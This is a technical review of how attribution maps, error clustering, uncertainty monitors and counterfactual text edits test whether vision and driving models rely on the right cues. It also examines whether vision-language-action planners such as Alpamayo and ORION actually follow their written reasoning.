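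Models that search for pictures matching a written query don't have wrong answers to count. For these, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, have software write a caption for every picture and compare how often each thing occurs in the top results and in the whole collection. When they searched a collection of faces for "good", one model ranked smiling people too highly. If the captions mention a thing in a share $\alpha$ of the pictures that contain it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't, the expected difference is

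$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}},$$

so even poor captions get the direction right as long as $\alpha > \beta$. This assumes that the captions are equally accurate for the top results and for the rest. Of 15 associations found in one collection of faces, 14 had the same direction in another. But a feature that the captions never mention, which could well include a slight blur, has $\alpha = \beta = 0$ and remains undetected.

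### From a suspicion to a test

Explanations have revealed faults that nobody suspected. Lapuschkin and colleagues found source tags, and blue strips at the edges of aeroplane pictures, without looking for them. Both were visible once someone looked, and both occurred in many of the pictures the team examined. An engineer could miss the blur because it is hard to see, and could miss a rare feature because they may never see a map that contains it.

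Attribution maps are much more likely to reveal a fault that an engineer already suspects, and Adebayo and colleagues advise engineers to compute them for pictures that contain the suspected feature and for the class it might predict. However, an engineer who knows that much can also add the feature to other pictures and count how often the prediction changes. This measure, the spurious score, detected both the blur and the tag. Attribution maps therefore work best when the engineer already has another way to find the fault. They would be most valuable for finding faults nobody suspected. The evidence on that use consists of a few striking discoveries and two studies in which most people did not clearly reject a network with a hidden shortcut.

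Suspicions can also come from knowing how people collected the data, as happened in the audit of COVID-19 detectors.

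## What have attribution maps revealed about driving models?

Attribution maps have mostly shown driving models relying on the features engineers hoped they would use, such as lane markings and other cars. The best-known early example is PilotNet, a network that NVIDIA trained to steer a car using images from a single front camera. Its output was $1/r$, where $r$ is the radius of the turn, so a straight road gives zero. The training data paired camera images with a human driver's steering. It also included images altered to make the car seem off-centre or at an angle, paired with the steering that would bring it back to the middle of the lane.

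Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, computed PilotNet's maps with a method simple enough to run in the test car. They averaged the feature maps in each of the five convolutional layers, which gives one grid $\bar A_\ell$ per layer. Starting from the deepest grid, they enlarged it to the size of the grid before it, multiplied the two cell by cell, and repeated this down to the camera picture:

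$$m_5 = \bar A_5, \qquad m_\ell = \bar A_\ell \cdot \mathrm{enlarge}(m_{\ell+1}).$$

A region of the attribution map is bright only if it is active in every layer. The maps highlighted lane lines and the lower parts of cars, but not a line belonging to a pedestrian crossing. On roads without markings, they highlighted parked cars or the grass at the edge. In one image, they highlighted a half-hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as the researchers knew, had never appeared in the training data.

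This method ignores the three layers that follow PilotNet's convolutional layers and turn the detected patterns into a steering command. Replacing those three layers' weights with random numbers would not change the map. By itself, the map therefore shows what the network detected, which may differ from what it used to steer.

Bojarski and colleagues tested the maps by altering 200 pictures. They widened the highlighted regions by 30 pixels and shifted them sideways, leaving the rest of the picture in place. For comparison, they also shifted only the background, and the whole picture. Shifting the highlighted regions changed the median steering command nearly as much as shifting everything, while shifting the background had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the highlighted regions as a group controlled the steering. It is weaker evidence about any one object because all the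 highlighted regions moved together, so the test doesn't show whether the construction vehicle made a difference. The map could also have been wrong for a few of the 200 pictures without much effect on the median.

### Removing highlights that do not matter

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested highlighted regions one at a time. Their network computes its own attention map while predicting the steering. It divides the image into a 10 by 20 grid, describes each cell with 64 numbers, and multiplies those numbers by an attention weight $\alpha_i$ before passing them to later layers. The weights add up to 1. A cell with a weight near zero can contribute very little to the steering, but a high weight doesn't guarantee an effect, because the later layers may not use the cell. For example, the network may give weight to bushes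 where road signs often stand, and only the later layers detect that there is no sign.

To find out which highlighted areas affected the steering prediction, Kim and Canny scattered 500 random points over the map, with more points where attention was high, and grouped neighbouring points into blobs. They blacked out each blob in the camera picture and kept it on the map only if the prediction got worse. In two collections of driving video, 62% and 58% of the blobs were removed. Kim and Canny call these blobs spurious, meaning that the network did not depend on them, not that it had learned a false cue.

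More than half of the highlights on the original maps would therefore have misled a passenger or an engineer. The true share may be somewhat lower, because if the model can steer by either lane line alone, neither will seem to matter when only one is covered at a time. The same problem arose with the pedestrian and the shiny road in the braking score $\max(p, s)$.

### The brake light

PilotNet and Kim and Canny's network both learned by imitating a human driver's commands. Imitation can produce a fault called causal confusion, in which the network responds to a consequence of the driver's action instead of its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, for example for a pedestrian. A network that can see the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on. If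 the dashboard were covered, the network would have to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian.

This is a thought experiment, but a small calculation shows why ordinary tests would miss such a fault. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, in which the driver brakes five times for 20 frames each, and the light follows the brake by one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it, which makes 10 errors, or 99% accuracy. But if the rule controlled the car, the car would never brake, because the light comes on only after the brake is pressed.

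De Haan and colleagues demonstrated the fault in simpler tasks, including the video game Pong, by printing the previous action as a number on the screen. Networks given this number predicted the expert's recorded moves slightly better but scored lower when they played. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the realistic streets of the game GTA V. Networks given the car's recent path had a lower prediction error on recorded data than networks without it (0.834 against 0.989). But when driving in the game, they collided almost twice as often (6.49 times on average against 3.38) and covered about half the distance.

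Researchers found the fault by comparing how networks with and without the extra information drove, and they needed no explanation of either network to do so. The remedy de Haan and colleagues propose also relies on interventions. They train one network that can drive with any subset of its inputs hidden, then find the best subset by letting the network drive or by asking an expert about the situations where its actions vary most between subsets.

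An attribution map would probably have shown the dashboard light if the engineer had looked at the right frames. The lamp is small and always in the same place, like the hospital tag on an X-ray, and it is lit in 95 of the 100 braking frames in the example. But it is off in the frame that matters most for safety, the first one with a pedestrian. The car doesn't brake there, and a map for "brake" might highlight nothing. The engineer could see that the pedestrian was missing from the map without learning that the network relied on the lamp.

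Other forms of causal confusion would be harder to see. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes two well-known ones. In the inertia problem, a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Speed enters the network as a number, so a map of the camera image cannot show its influence, although an engineer could compute an attribution score for it too. In the copycat problem, a network that receives several past frames learns to repeat its last action. It could infer that action from how the lane lines moved between frames, and then a map would highlight the lane lines, as it would for a network that drives well.

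*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues tested their remedy in simplified environments where they had added the misleading cue themselves. Later researchers have found separate fixes for different forms of the fault, but *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* still calls the whole family of faults "a standing hazard of imitation learning".

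### Grouping a network's errors

Engineers who already have thousands of wrong predictions face a different task: finding out how many separate causes lie behind them. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) developed a tool for this called HUDD in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*. They worked with IEE, which supplies sensors to carmakers, mainly on networks that monitor the driver. One estimates gaze direction, another detects closed eyes, and others find the pose of the head and the outlines of the face.

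HUDD resembles SpRAy, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used to sort attribution maps for horses and aeroplanes. Unlike SpRAy, HUDD uses only images that the network got wrong, and it compares relevance inside the network instead of on the image.

1. For every wrong prediction, layer-wise relevance propagation gives a score to each unit in each layer.
2. For each layer, the software measures the distance between every two pictures $a$ and $b$ as $\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(H^a_{ij}-H^b_{ij})^2}$, where $H^a$ and $H^b$ are their tables of scores, rescaled to a common range.
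3. It merges the closest pictures into groups step by step, and stops where further splitting would hardly make the groups more uniform.
4. It keeps the layer with the most uniform groups.
5. An engineer looks at about five pictures from each group and decides what they have in common.

The gaze network made 5,371 errors on its test pictures, and HUDD sorted them into 16 groups. An engineer would have to look at 80 of these pictures, or 1.5%. In some groups the eyelid almost hid the pupil. Another contained eyes looking straight ahead, a direction for which the network had no label. In two of the head-pose network's groups, the person's teeth were showing, which never happened in the training pictures. Teeth are the kind of cause that engineers would not have listed in advance, although Fahmy and colleagues did not edit the pictures to confirm that teeth caused the errors.

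Because a simulator generated the images, the team could also check the groups against the simulator's settings. They counted a group as explained if its images had similar values for some setting, such as head angle, and if the average was near a value where errors would be expected. This was true of 87% of the groups for gaze, 88% for head pose and 57% for closed eyes.

HUDD can also select new training images that resemble the groups. Fahmy and colleagues compared this with two simpler selection methods, and engineers had to label the same number of images for all three.

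| Network | Before | After HUDD | After the better simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
| Closed eyes | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% |
| Face outlines | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% |
| Glasses | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% |

HUDD came first every time, but by only 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. Nearly all of the improvement came from retraining on more pictures.

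The same research group later tested whether the heatmaps were necessary. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) compared 99 ways of grouping errors with known causes, such as poor lighting or a badly adjusted camera. The best one used no heatmaps and instead grouped the pictures by features from a network pretrained on general photographs. With the best methods, 94% of the pictures in a group shared one cause on average, and the groups covered 97% of the causes.

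For the horse pictures, in contrast, only the attribution maps isolated the source tags. This is probably because dim light, unlike a small tag, changes the whole picture, so any good description of the picture captures it. All these methods start from known errors, so they miss a shortcut as long as it gives correct answers.

### Warning of a failure before it happens

A car could also compute attribution maps while it drives and raise an alarm when they look unusual. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) builds such a monitor for DAVE-2, an NVIDIA steering network, in a driving simulator. The monitor computes a SmoothGrad map for each frame and reduces it to one number. The paper tries three such numbers: the map's average brightness, the map's change since the previous frame, and the error a second network makes when it compresses and rebuilds the map. The second network is trained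 only on maps from normal driving, so it rebuilds unusual maps badly. The monitor raises an alarm when the highest value within a second exceeds a threshold that 95% of values in normal sunny driving stay below.

The car left the road 349 times in the test. About a third of these failures happened in snow, rain, fog or darkness, conditions DAVE-2 was not trained on. The rest happened in sunshine with deliberately damaged versions of the network, such as ones trained with wrong labels. The table compares the monitor based on changes in the map with SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that applies the rebuilding idea to the camera picture and uses no information from the steering network. The figures are averages for alarms one to three seconds before the failure.

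| Conditions | ThirdEye: failures predicted | ThirdEye: alarms that were right | SelfOracle: failures predicted | SelfOracle: alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather and darkness | 100% | 30% | 87% | 23% |
| Milder weather | 96% | 34% | 98% | 23% |
| Damaged networks | 100% | 69% | 74% | 48% |
| Average | 99% | 44% | 86% | 31% |

In bad weather, the alarm may partly be responding to the weather itself, since snow changes the picture and therefore the map. The damaged networks are a better test because they drove in ordinary sunshine, and there the maps did contain information that the camera pictures lacked. But Stocco and colleagues had set the threshold with the undamaged network. A damaged network could produce unusual maps all the time, so the monitor might detect that the network was bad without detecting the moment of danger. The monitor did as well three seconds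 before a failure as one second before, which is consistent with this possibility.

Uncertainty estimates from the networks themselves can also warn of failures. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) trained several copies of the steering network from different random starting points and measured how far their commands disagreed. On the ThirdEye benchmarks, this disagreement predicted failures better than the attention maps did, and with less computation. It caught most failures without false alarms. Two of the three researchers had also developed ThirdEye, so they had little reason to favour a competing method.

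### Six cameras and three statistics

DAVE-2 uses one camera to produce a single steering angle, whereas modern end-to-end planners use images from six cameras to produce a path. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed attribution maps for three of these planners, UniAD and the more recent GenAD and BridgeAD, and tested whether the maps could predict bad paths.

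Their method cuts all six pictures into small regions and looks for the ones on which the planned path depends. Let $V$ be the set of all regions, $\hat y$ the original path, and $\hat y(S)$ the path that the planner produces when it receives only the regions in $S$ and a neutral filling everywhere else. A set of regions gets the score

$$F(S) = -\lambda_{\text{suf}}\,\lVert \hat y(S) - \hat y\rVert_2 + \lambda_{\text{nec}}\,\lVert \hat y(V\setminus S) - \hat y\rVert_2 .$$

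The first term measures sufficiency and the second measures comprehensiveness, here called necessity. Both use distances between paths instead of differences in a score. The constants $\lambda$ weight the terms. The software repeatedly adds the region that raises $F$ most, and each region's attribution is the amount by which it raises $F$ when added. To save time, the software first ranks groups of neighbouring regions and then the regions within each group.

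Combining the two terms does not settle the disagreement between them. For the braking scores $\max(p,s)$, $(p+s)/2$ and $\min(p,s)$, with both inputs at 1 and equal weights of 1, this method gives the pedestrian and the shine 1 point each in all three cases, although the three networks behave differently on a dry road. Yang and colleagues don't need such distinctions, however, because they use only the overall shape of the map. They expected a planner to be at greater risk if it depended on very little of what the cameras could see, and they measured this dependence in three ways:

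- Attribution entropy is $H = -\sum p \log p$, where $p$ is each pixel's share of the total attribution over all six pictures. It is low if a few pixels have most of the attribution. Halving the number of equally important pixels lowers it by $\log 2$, about 0.69.
- Spatial variance is the average squared distance of the attribution from its centre within each picture, with more weight for cameras that have more attribution. It is low if the attribution lies close together.
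- The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how unevenly the cameras share the attribution. If $m_c$ is the total for camera $c$, it is $\sum_c\sum_{c'}|m_c - m_{c'}| \,/\, \big(12\sum_c m_c\big)$. Six equal cameras give 0. If the front camera has half of the attribution and the others a tenth each, the result is 0.33, and if one camera has everything, it is 0.83.

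The test used the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Yang and colleagues counted a collision if the car, following the planned path, would have overlapped any recorded obstacle. They also measured path error, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. A simple regression combined the three statistics into one warning score.

Crowded scenes might cause both unusual maps and collisions, so the researchers made similar predictions from the scene alone. They first used three controls (the number of visible objects, their spread within the pictures and their distribution over the cameras). They then tried ten others, including the car's own speed and the number of approaching vehicles.

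| Measure | Predictor | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions (AUROC) | Entropy | 0.721 | 0.691 | 0.606 |
| | Spatial variance | 0.615 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| | Gini coefficient | 0.647 | 0.628 | 0.602 |
| | All three map statistics | 0.768 | 0.770 | 0.765 |
| | Three scene controls | 0.611 | 0.552 | 0.635 |
| | Ten other scene controls | 0.702 | 0.689 | 0.477 |
| Path error (rank correlation) | All three map statistics | 0.310 | 0.299 | 0.307 |
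| | Ten other scene controls | 0.071 | 0.405 | 0.025 |

The three statistics together reached an AUROC of about 0.77 for every planner. They did equally well on scenes the regression had not seen (0.76 to 0.78), so overfitting does not explain the result. With maps from RISE, an unrelated method that hides random parts of the images, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.73, still above chance.

The scene controls predict collisions less well than the map statistics, though for BridgeAD and UniAD the set of ten comes fairly close. The map statistics correlate only weakly with path error, since a value of 0.30 means they account for about 9% of the variation in rank. For UniAD, the car's speed alone correlated with path error at 0.399, better than all three map statistics combined. A faster car covers more ground, which makes any error in its path longer, and UniAD may also extrapolate from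 its own speed instead of using the cameras. The maps still add some information, because including their statistics with the ten controls raised UniAD's correlation from 0.405 to 0.478.

### What an AUROC of 0.77 means for an alarm

The AUROC measures only how well the warning score ranks cases. A driver or safety engineer would rather know how often an alarm is right, which also depends on how rare collisions are.

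Suppose the threshold is set so that the alarm catches 70% of collisions (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 70% of safe cases (its specificity). This is a realistic pair of values for an AUROC of 0.77 if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Yang and colleagues do not report how often the planned paths led to collisions, so assume 1%. Of 10,000 cases, 100 then involve a collision and 9,900 do not. The alarm sounds in 70 of the first group and in 2,970 of the second:

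$$\frac{70}{70 + 2{,}970} \approx 2.3\%.$$

Only about one in 43 alarms would be right, and 30 collisions would happen without warning. With a stricter threshold that kept the alarm silent in 95% of safe cases, it would catch only about 27 of the 100 collisions under the same assumptions, and 5% of its alarms would be right. For half of the alarms to be right while the alarm still caught 70% of collisions, it could sound in only 0.7% of safe cases.

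A car that braked or called for help at each of these alarms would be unusable. The same score could still help engineers sort recordings in a laboratory. They would find 70% of the collisions by reviewing the 3,040 flagged cases, less than a third of the total. Yang and colleagues flagged the 10% of unseen cases with the highest predicted path error. These included 40% to 42% of the cases with the worst actual errors, about four times as many as a random 10% would include.

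Even this depends on what counts as a failure. The nuScenes test is open-loop, meaning the planner proposes a path for a recorded scene but the car never follows it. The next image was recorded where the human driver went, so small errors can't build up, and the other drivers don't react. A planner that passes safely to the left of an obstacle gets a large path error if the human driver passed on the right. Wang and colleagues' networks predicted recorded driving better but drove worse, which is a reason to doubt that results on recordings carry over to the road. ThirdEye's test was closed-loop, since the simulated car did leave the road, but its scenery and network were much simpler.

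For now, the maps take too long to compute for use in a moving car. One map took 174 seconds for GenAD, 268 for BridgeAD and 1,270 (about 21 minutes) for UniAD, because the method reruns the planner for every set of regions it tries. ThirdEye's warnings, by comparison, came up to three seconds before the failure. In a laboratory, maps for 1,000 UniAD cases would take about 15 days if computed one after another. Yang and colleagues suggest that gradient-based methods might be fast enough for monitoring, but their own comparison with RISE indicates that warnings get worse when the maps are poorer.

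None of these studies documents anyone using attribution to find a fault in a deployed vehicle. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes PilotNet as a research system, and Fahmy and colleagues tried HUDD on networks that IEE was still developing. A manufacturer may have found such a fault without publishing it, since companies have little reason to advertise faults in their cars.

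## Does a driving model's written reasoning explain its driving?

Attribution maps for modern planners take minutes to compute, whereas a vision-language-action model (VLA) writes its explanation in the same run that produces its path. The text is also easier to read than a heatmap. A sentence such as "slow down for the cyclist joining from the right" states a decision and its cause, and an engineer can compare both with the video. However, a sentence can match the path without having affected it. Researchers can test for this by changing the words, keeping the other inputs fixed and checking whether the path changes.

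### How the text reaches the path

A VLA first generates a text $c$ from its inputs $x$, and then a path $a$ from both:

$$c \sim p(c \mid x), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid c, x).$$

Because $x$ appears in the second step too, the path need not depend on the text. The models that researchers have tested connect the two in different ways:

- ORION's language model answers three questions at every step. It describes the scene, lists the important objects and recommends an action, and each answer becomes part of the input for the next question. A final pass condenses the images and all three answers into a list of numbers, from which another network generates the path.
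- AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with action tokens, which stand for short movements from a fixed list. It predicts them one at a time, as it does words.
- Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5, both from NVIDIA, write a single sentence called a chain of causation. A separate decoder starts from random noise and refines it into a path over several steps, using the stored results for both the images and the sentence.

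NVIDIA designed its training sentences to explain driving decisions. *Alpamayo-R1* criticises earlier training texts for vague advice to be cautious, irrelevant causes such as sunny weather, and mentions of events that happen only later in the recording. NVIDIA's sentences each link one specific decision to evidence already visible, and the company wants these decisions to "directly condition or control" the car's path. It also used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its outputs, to reward agreement between text and path. This raised NVIDIA's measure of agreement by 37%.

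However, a model's written reasoning can agree with its driving even if the driving doesn't depend on the reasoning. Similarly, a passenger who sees the same road as the driver can call out every turn just before the driver makes it, without influencing the steering.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) gave an early reason to doubt that written reasoning explains a model's driving. It compared driving models trained with and without various kinds of information. Leaving out the written reasoning made little difference to the planning scores, while leaving out the car's own motion and the navigation instructions lowered them a lot. The paper proposes that the reasoning is a by-product of training. But because it compared differently trained models, it could not show whether any one model's planned path depended on its written reasoning.

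### Editing the model's own words

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this directly. The team, at the South Korean institute KAIST, let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the same model generate a path from the edited version. The edits were:

- Delete: remove the text.
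- Filler: replace it with meaningless dots of the same length.
- Swap: insert the decision sentence from another scene.
- Mistake: have a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right".
- Negate: replace the decision with a fixed sentence stating the opposite.

Any change in wording might move the path a little, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

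$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrase}}, a_{\text{self}}).$$

Here $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path from the unedited text, $a_T$ is the path after edit $T$, and $D$ is the average distance between corresponding points on two paths. The table gives the effect of each edit as a percentage of how far the path moved when the team blanked the cameras. The team used 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV, two collections of real driving recordings.

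| Edit | AutoVLA, DriveLM | ORION, DriveLM | AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 19.0 | 7.4 | 25.9 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
| Filler | 16.6 | 8.0 | 17.1 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Swap | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 14.5 |
| Mistake | 8.3 | −0.7 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 19.5 |
| Negate | 0.7 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 18.3 |

AutoVLA and ORION depended on having some text in the usual place, but much less on its content. In Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, all three changes of meaning moved the path, while deleting the sentence had hardly more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo-R1 responded clearly only to the rewritten decisions.

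Changing the meaning of the written reasoning never had more than 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras, and Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and driving are weakly coupled. That percentage makes the effect sound smaller than it is, because blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison. Rewriting the decisions moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 0.64 m on average and its endpoint by 2.1 m, enough to matter beside a parked lorry or at a stop line. However, $D$ ignores direction, so a path that moved the wrong way counts as much as one that followed the new text.

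The team also used image-editing software to erase objects that the models had named as reasons, such as a stopped truck, along with their shadows and reflections. When the models ran again on the edited images, their new texts no longer mentioned the missing objects, an encouraging sign that the texts depend on the camera images. But the paths did not always match the new texts. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. After the edit, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

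### Left, right and bends in the road

The KAIST study also examined texts that nobody had edited. The researchers selected scenes in which a model had written that it would move left or right, and checked which side its path ended on. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes from DriveLM. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about as often as expected by chance. The median endpoints of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths were 0.01 m apart, compared with 7.06 m for AutoVLA.

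This looks like a model contradicting itself 84 times, but the measure may be unable to detect the manoeuvres in question. The examples from Alpamayo-1.5 in the paper are small nudges around obstacles within a lane. Its path covers 6.4 seconds and is measured from the car's position and heading at the start. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the car travels $d = 96$ m in that time. If the road bends with radius $R$, the bend alone moves the endpoint sideways by about

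$$\frac{d^2}{2R} = \frac{96^2}{2 \times 500} \approx 9.2 \text{ m}$$

for a radius of 500 m. Suppose the car nudges 1 m to the right on a road that bends left. Its path ends about 8 m to the left of where it was heading, and the test counts a contradiction although the car did exactly what the text described. Even an almost straight road with a radius of 4 km moves the endpoint by more than 1 m. The car may also have returned to the middle of its lane before the path ends.

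If left and right bends are equally common and unrelated to the side the obstacle is on, a model that always nudged as stated would still score about 50%. The Alpamayo results are therefore weak evidence that the model's driving contradicts its reasoning, unless many of the 155 statements were about turns at junctions, which the measure would detect easily. A fairer test would measure the nudge from the centre of the lane, or compare the path with the one the model generates in the same scene after the words "keep lane".

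AutoVLA's high score calls for caution for a different reason. Paths that end 7 m apart are probably turns, and AutoVLA receives a driving instruction as input, so its text and path could both follow that instruction. In the editing test on the same recordings, swapping the decision sentence had only 0.5% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

### Shuffled words and a false "road is clear"

ORION shows even more clearly that a model's text can agree with its driving without the driving depending on the text. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber, 2026) tested ORION and the two Alpamayo models in the driving simulator CARLA. The first test compared the action in each text (speed up, keep speed or slow down) with what the car was about to do. ORION's texts and actions agreed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario and the distance to the obstacle. Alpamayo-1.5's agreement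 fell as low as 13% on the approach to a stopped car. Much of this drop occurred because the Alpamayo models braked early and were already crawling while their texts still called for braking.

The researchers then replaced the texts. One replacement, which ORION had written itself, shortened the planned path over the next three seconds by 0.44 m on average, so the car slowed down even though the text recommended keeping speed. The same words shuffled into nonsense shortened the path by 0.43 m, and a text that only repeated the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 m.

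Meaningful warnings had the wrong effect on ORION, which drove faster with a text about a pedestrian blocking the lane (8.2 metres per second on average) than with its own texts (6.5). So its text does influence its driving, but through patterns such as length and particular words. Text and action agree because both respond to the same images.

Alpamayo-1.5's plans changed with the meaning of the reasoning text. On an empty road, the sentence "Stop for the pedestrian in the lane because it is blocking the lane" shortened the planned path by 0.35 m over two seconds. A similar sentence about a stationary car shortened it by 0.39 m, and one calling for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 m. The effects built up when the simulated car followed the altered plans. After 5.9 seconds, it was 15 m behind its normal position with the pedestrian sentence and 20 m behind with the car sentence.

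Nguyen and colleagues report effect sizes (Cohen's $d$) of about −1 for both warnings. Cohen's $d$ is the average change divided by the standard deviation, so even a small change in the car's path can give a large effect size if it varies little from case to case. For Alpamayo-R1, the same warnings shortened the path by only 4 to 7 cm but also gave values near −1, calculated from the averages of whole runs.

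The most worrying experiment placed an obstacle on a simulated road and repeatedly fed Alpamayo-1.5 a false sentence saying that the road was clear and it should accelerate. With its own sentences, the car always stopped. With the false one, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false sentence had no effect. Four runs per condition are too few to estimate a crash rate, but they show that wrong text can cause a crash.

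If the text is faithful, meaning that it influences the car's path, an engineer can learn from it, but a mistaken sentence can also steer the car. On a quiet suburban route, Alpamayo-1.5 on its own wrote about speed bumps and animals that were not there, got stuck, and failed to finish in any of four attempts. When the researchers supplied the sentence about a clear road, it finished every time.

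### Weakly coupled or strongly causal?

Manalu and colleagues call the link between Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning and its driving weak, while Nguyen and colleagues call the model's text "strongly causal". Their measurements agree more than their conclusions do. Both found that the content of ORION's text matters less than its form, and that meaning matters more for Alpamayo-1.5 than for Alpamayo-R1. Manalu and colleagues attribute the difference between the Alpamayo models to reinforcement learning alone, but Nguyen and colleagues add that the newer model has a stronger language model and more training data.

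Much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams scaled the change in the path. One divided it by the effect of blanking the cameras, and the other divided it by its own variation. A rough calculation allows a comparison in metres. If constant extra braking shortens a path by 0.35 to 0.39 m in two seconds, it shortens the path by $(6.4/2)^2 \approx 10$ times as much in 6.4 seconds, or about 3.5 to 4 m. The strongest edit in the KAIST study moved the endpoint by 2.1 m, after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase. By this estimate, the simulator results are about twice as large.

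Differences between the test scenes probably explain the rest. NVIDIA trained its models on real video, which looks different from CARLA's graphics. Nguyen and colleagues think this weakens the models' vision and gives the text more influence, so they treat the effects they measured as upper bounds. They also tested sentences about obstacles on empty roads, where text that says to stop changes the plan a great deal. The KAIST recordings contained ordinary traffic, and some of the edits changed only which side the car should favour.

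*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5 under conditions between these two, in a simulator built from real recordings that let the car follow its own plans. A separate network read the images and the model's unfinished sentence of reasoning, estimated whether the sentence would be correct, and made better continuations more likely. This raised the share of correct sentences from 75.9% to 90.0%, as judged by another AI model.

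On the 300 clips where the unaided car had strayed furthest from the recorded route, collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7% with better reasoning. The driving model stayed the same, so the improvement came through the text. Over all 888 clips, collisions fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which was not statistically significant. These percentages imply that collisions on the other 588 clips rose slightly, from 98 to 104.

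In the same paper, Karnik and colleagues showed that this result doesn't hold for every model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. When they made a robot arm's written reasoning more accurate in a similar way, its success rate did not improve. The arm did about as well with gibberish in place of its reasoning as with a correct description.

The evidence indicates that the sentence Alpamayo-1.5 writes is one influence on the car's path, along with the images and the car's own motion. An engineer who reads "stop for the pedestrian" learns something about why the car is braking, but she can't assume that the car would have kept going without that sentence.

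### A changed sentence as a warning

A model's written reasoning could be useful as a warning even if it explained nothing. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested this at NVIDIA on the company's own model, Alpamayo-R1. They ran it on 1,996 recorded scenes, then again after adding artificial fog, camera noise, darkness or glare, and checked whether the reasoning changed by even one word. The new path differed from the original by an average of 21.8 m when the reasoning changed and 4.1 m when it stayed the same.

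These distances are larger than the typical deviation at a single point, because the paper's formula takes the square root of the sum of the squared deviations at all 64 points of the path. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ gives a typical deviation per point of 2.7 m for changed sentences and 0.5 m for unchanged ones. Even with the heaviest noise, the average distance from the human driver's path rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 m, so the model must often have switched to a different path that was about as good.

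Priyadershi and Frtunikj treated a changed sentence as an alarm for a path difference above 5 m (about 0.6 m per point).

| Condition | Events caught | False alarms among other cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 78.7% | 4.1% | 0.873 |
| Light fog | 76.5% | 3.7% | 0.864 |
| Heavy fog | 60.0% | 10.2% | 0.749 |
| Darkness | 63.5% | 12.8% | 0.754 |
| Severe noise | 63.3% | 27.1% | 0.681 |

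The alarm works less well as the camera images get worse, which is when it is most needed. With severe noise, the model often kept writing fluent sentences that no longer matched the scene, and its confidence did not drop. At least 79% of alarms were correct in every condition, partly because the events were common (18% to 71% of cases). Collisions are much rarer, so most alarms for them would be false, as with the warnings based on attribution maps.

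A car in fog also has no clear image of the same scene to compare against. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge this and suggest watching for sudden changes between the model's successive sentences instead, but they have not yet tested the idea. They also describe the link between sentence and path as a correlation. Fog could change both by disrupting the image processing they share.

The researchers also stopped the model from writing its sentence. The average path error rose from 2.06 to 2.33 m, and performance fell most in lane changes. Writing the sentence therefore seems to help the model drive, but this doesn't show that the sentence faithfully explains the driving. The extra computation might help regardless of what the words mean, and the researchers did not test meaningless text of the same length.

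### Questions about causes

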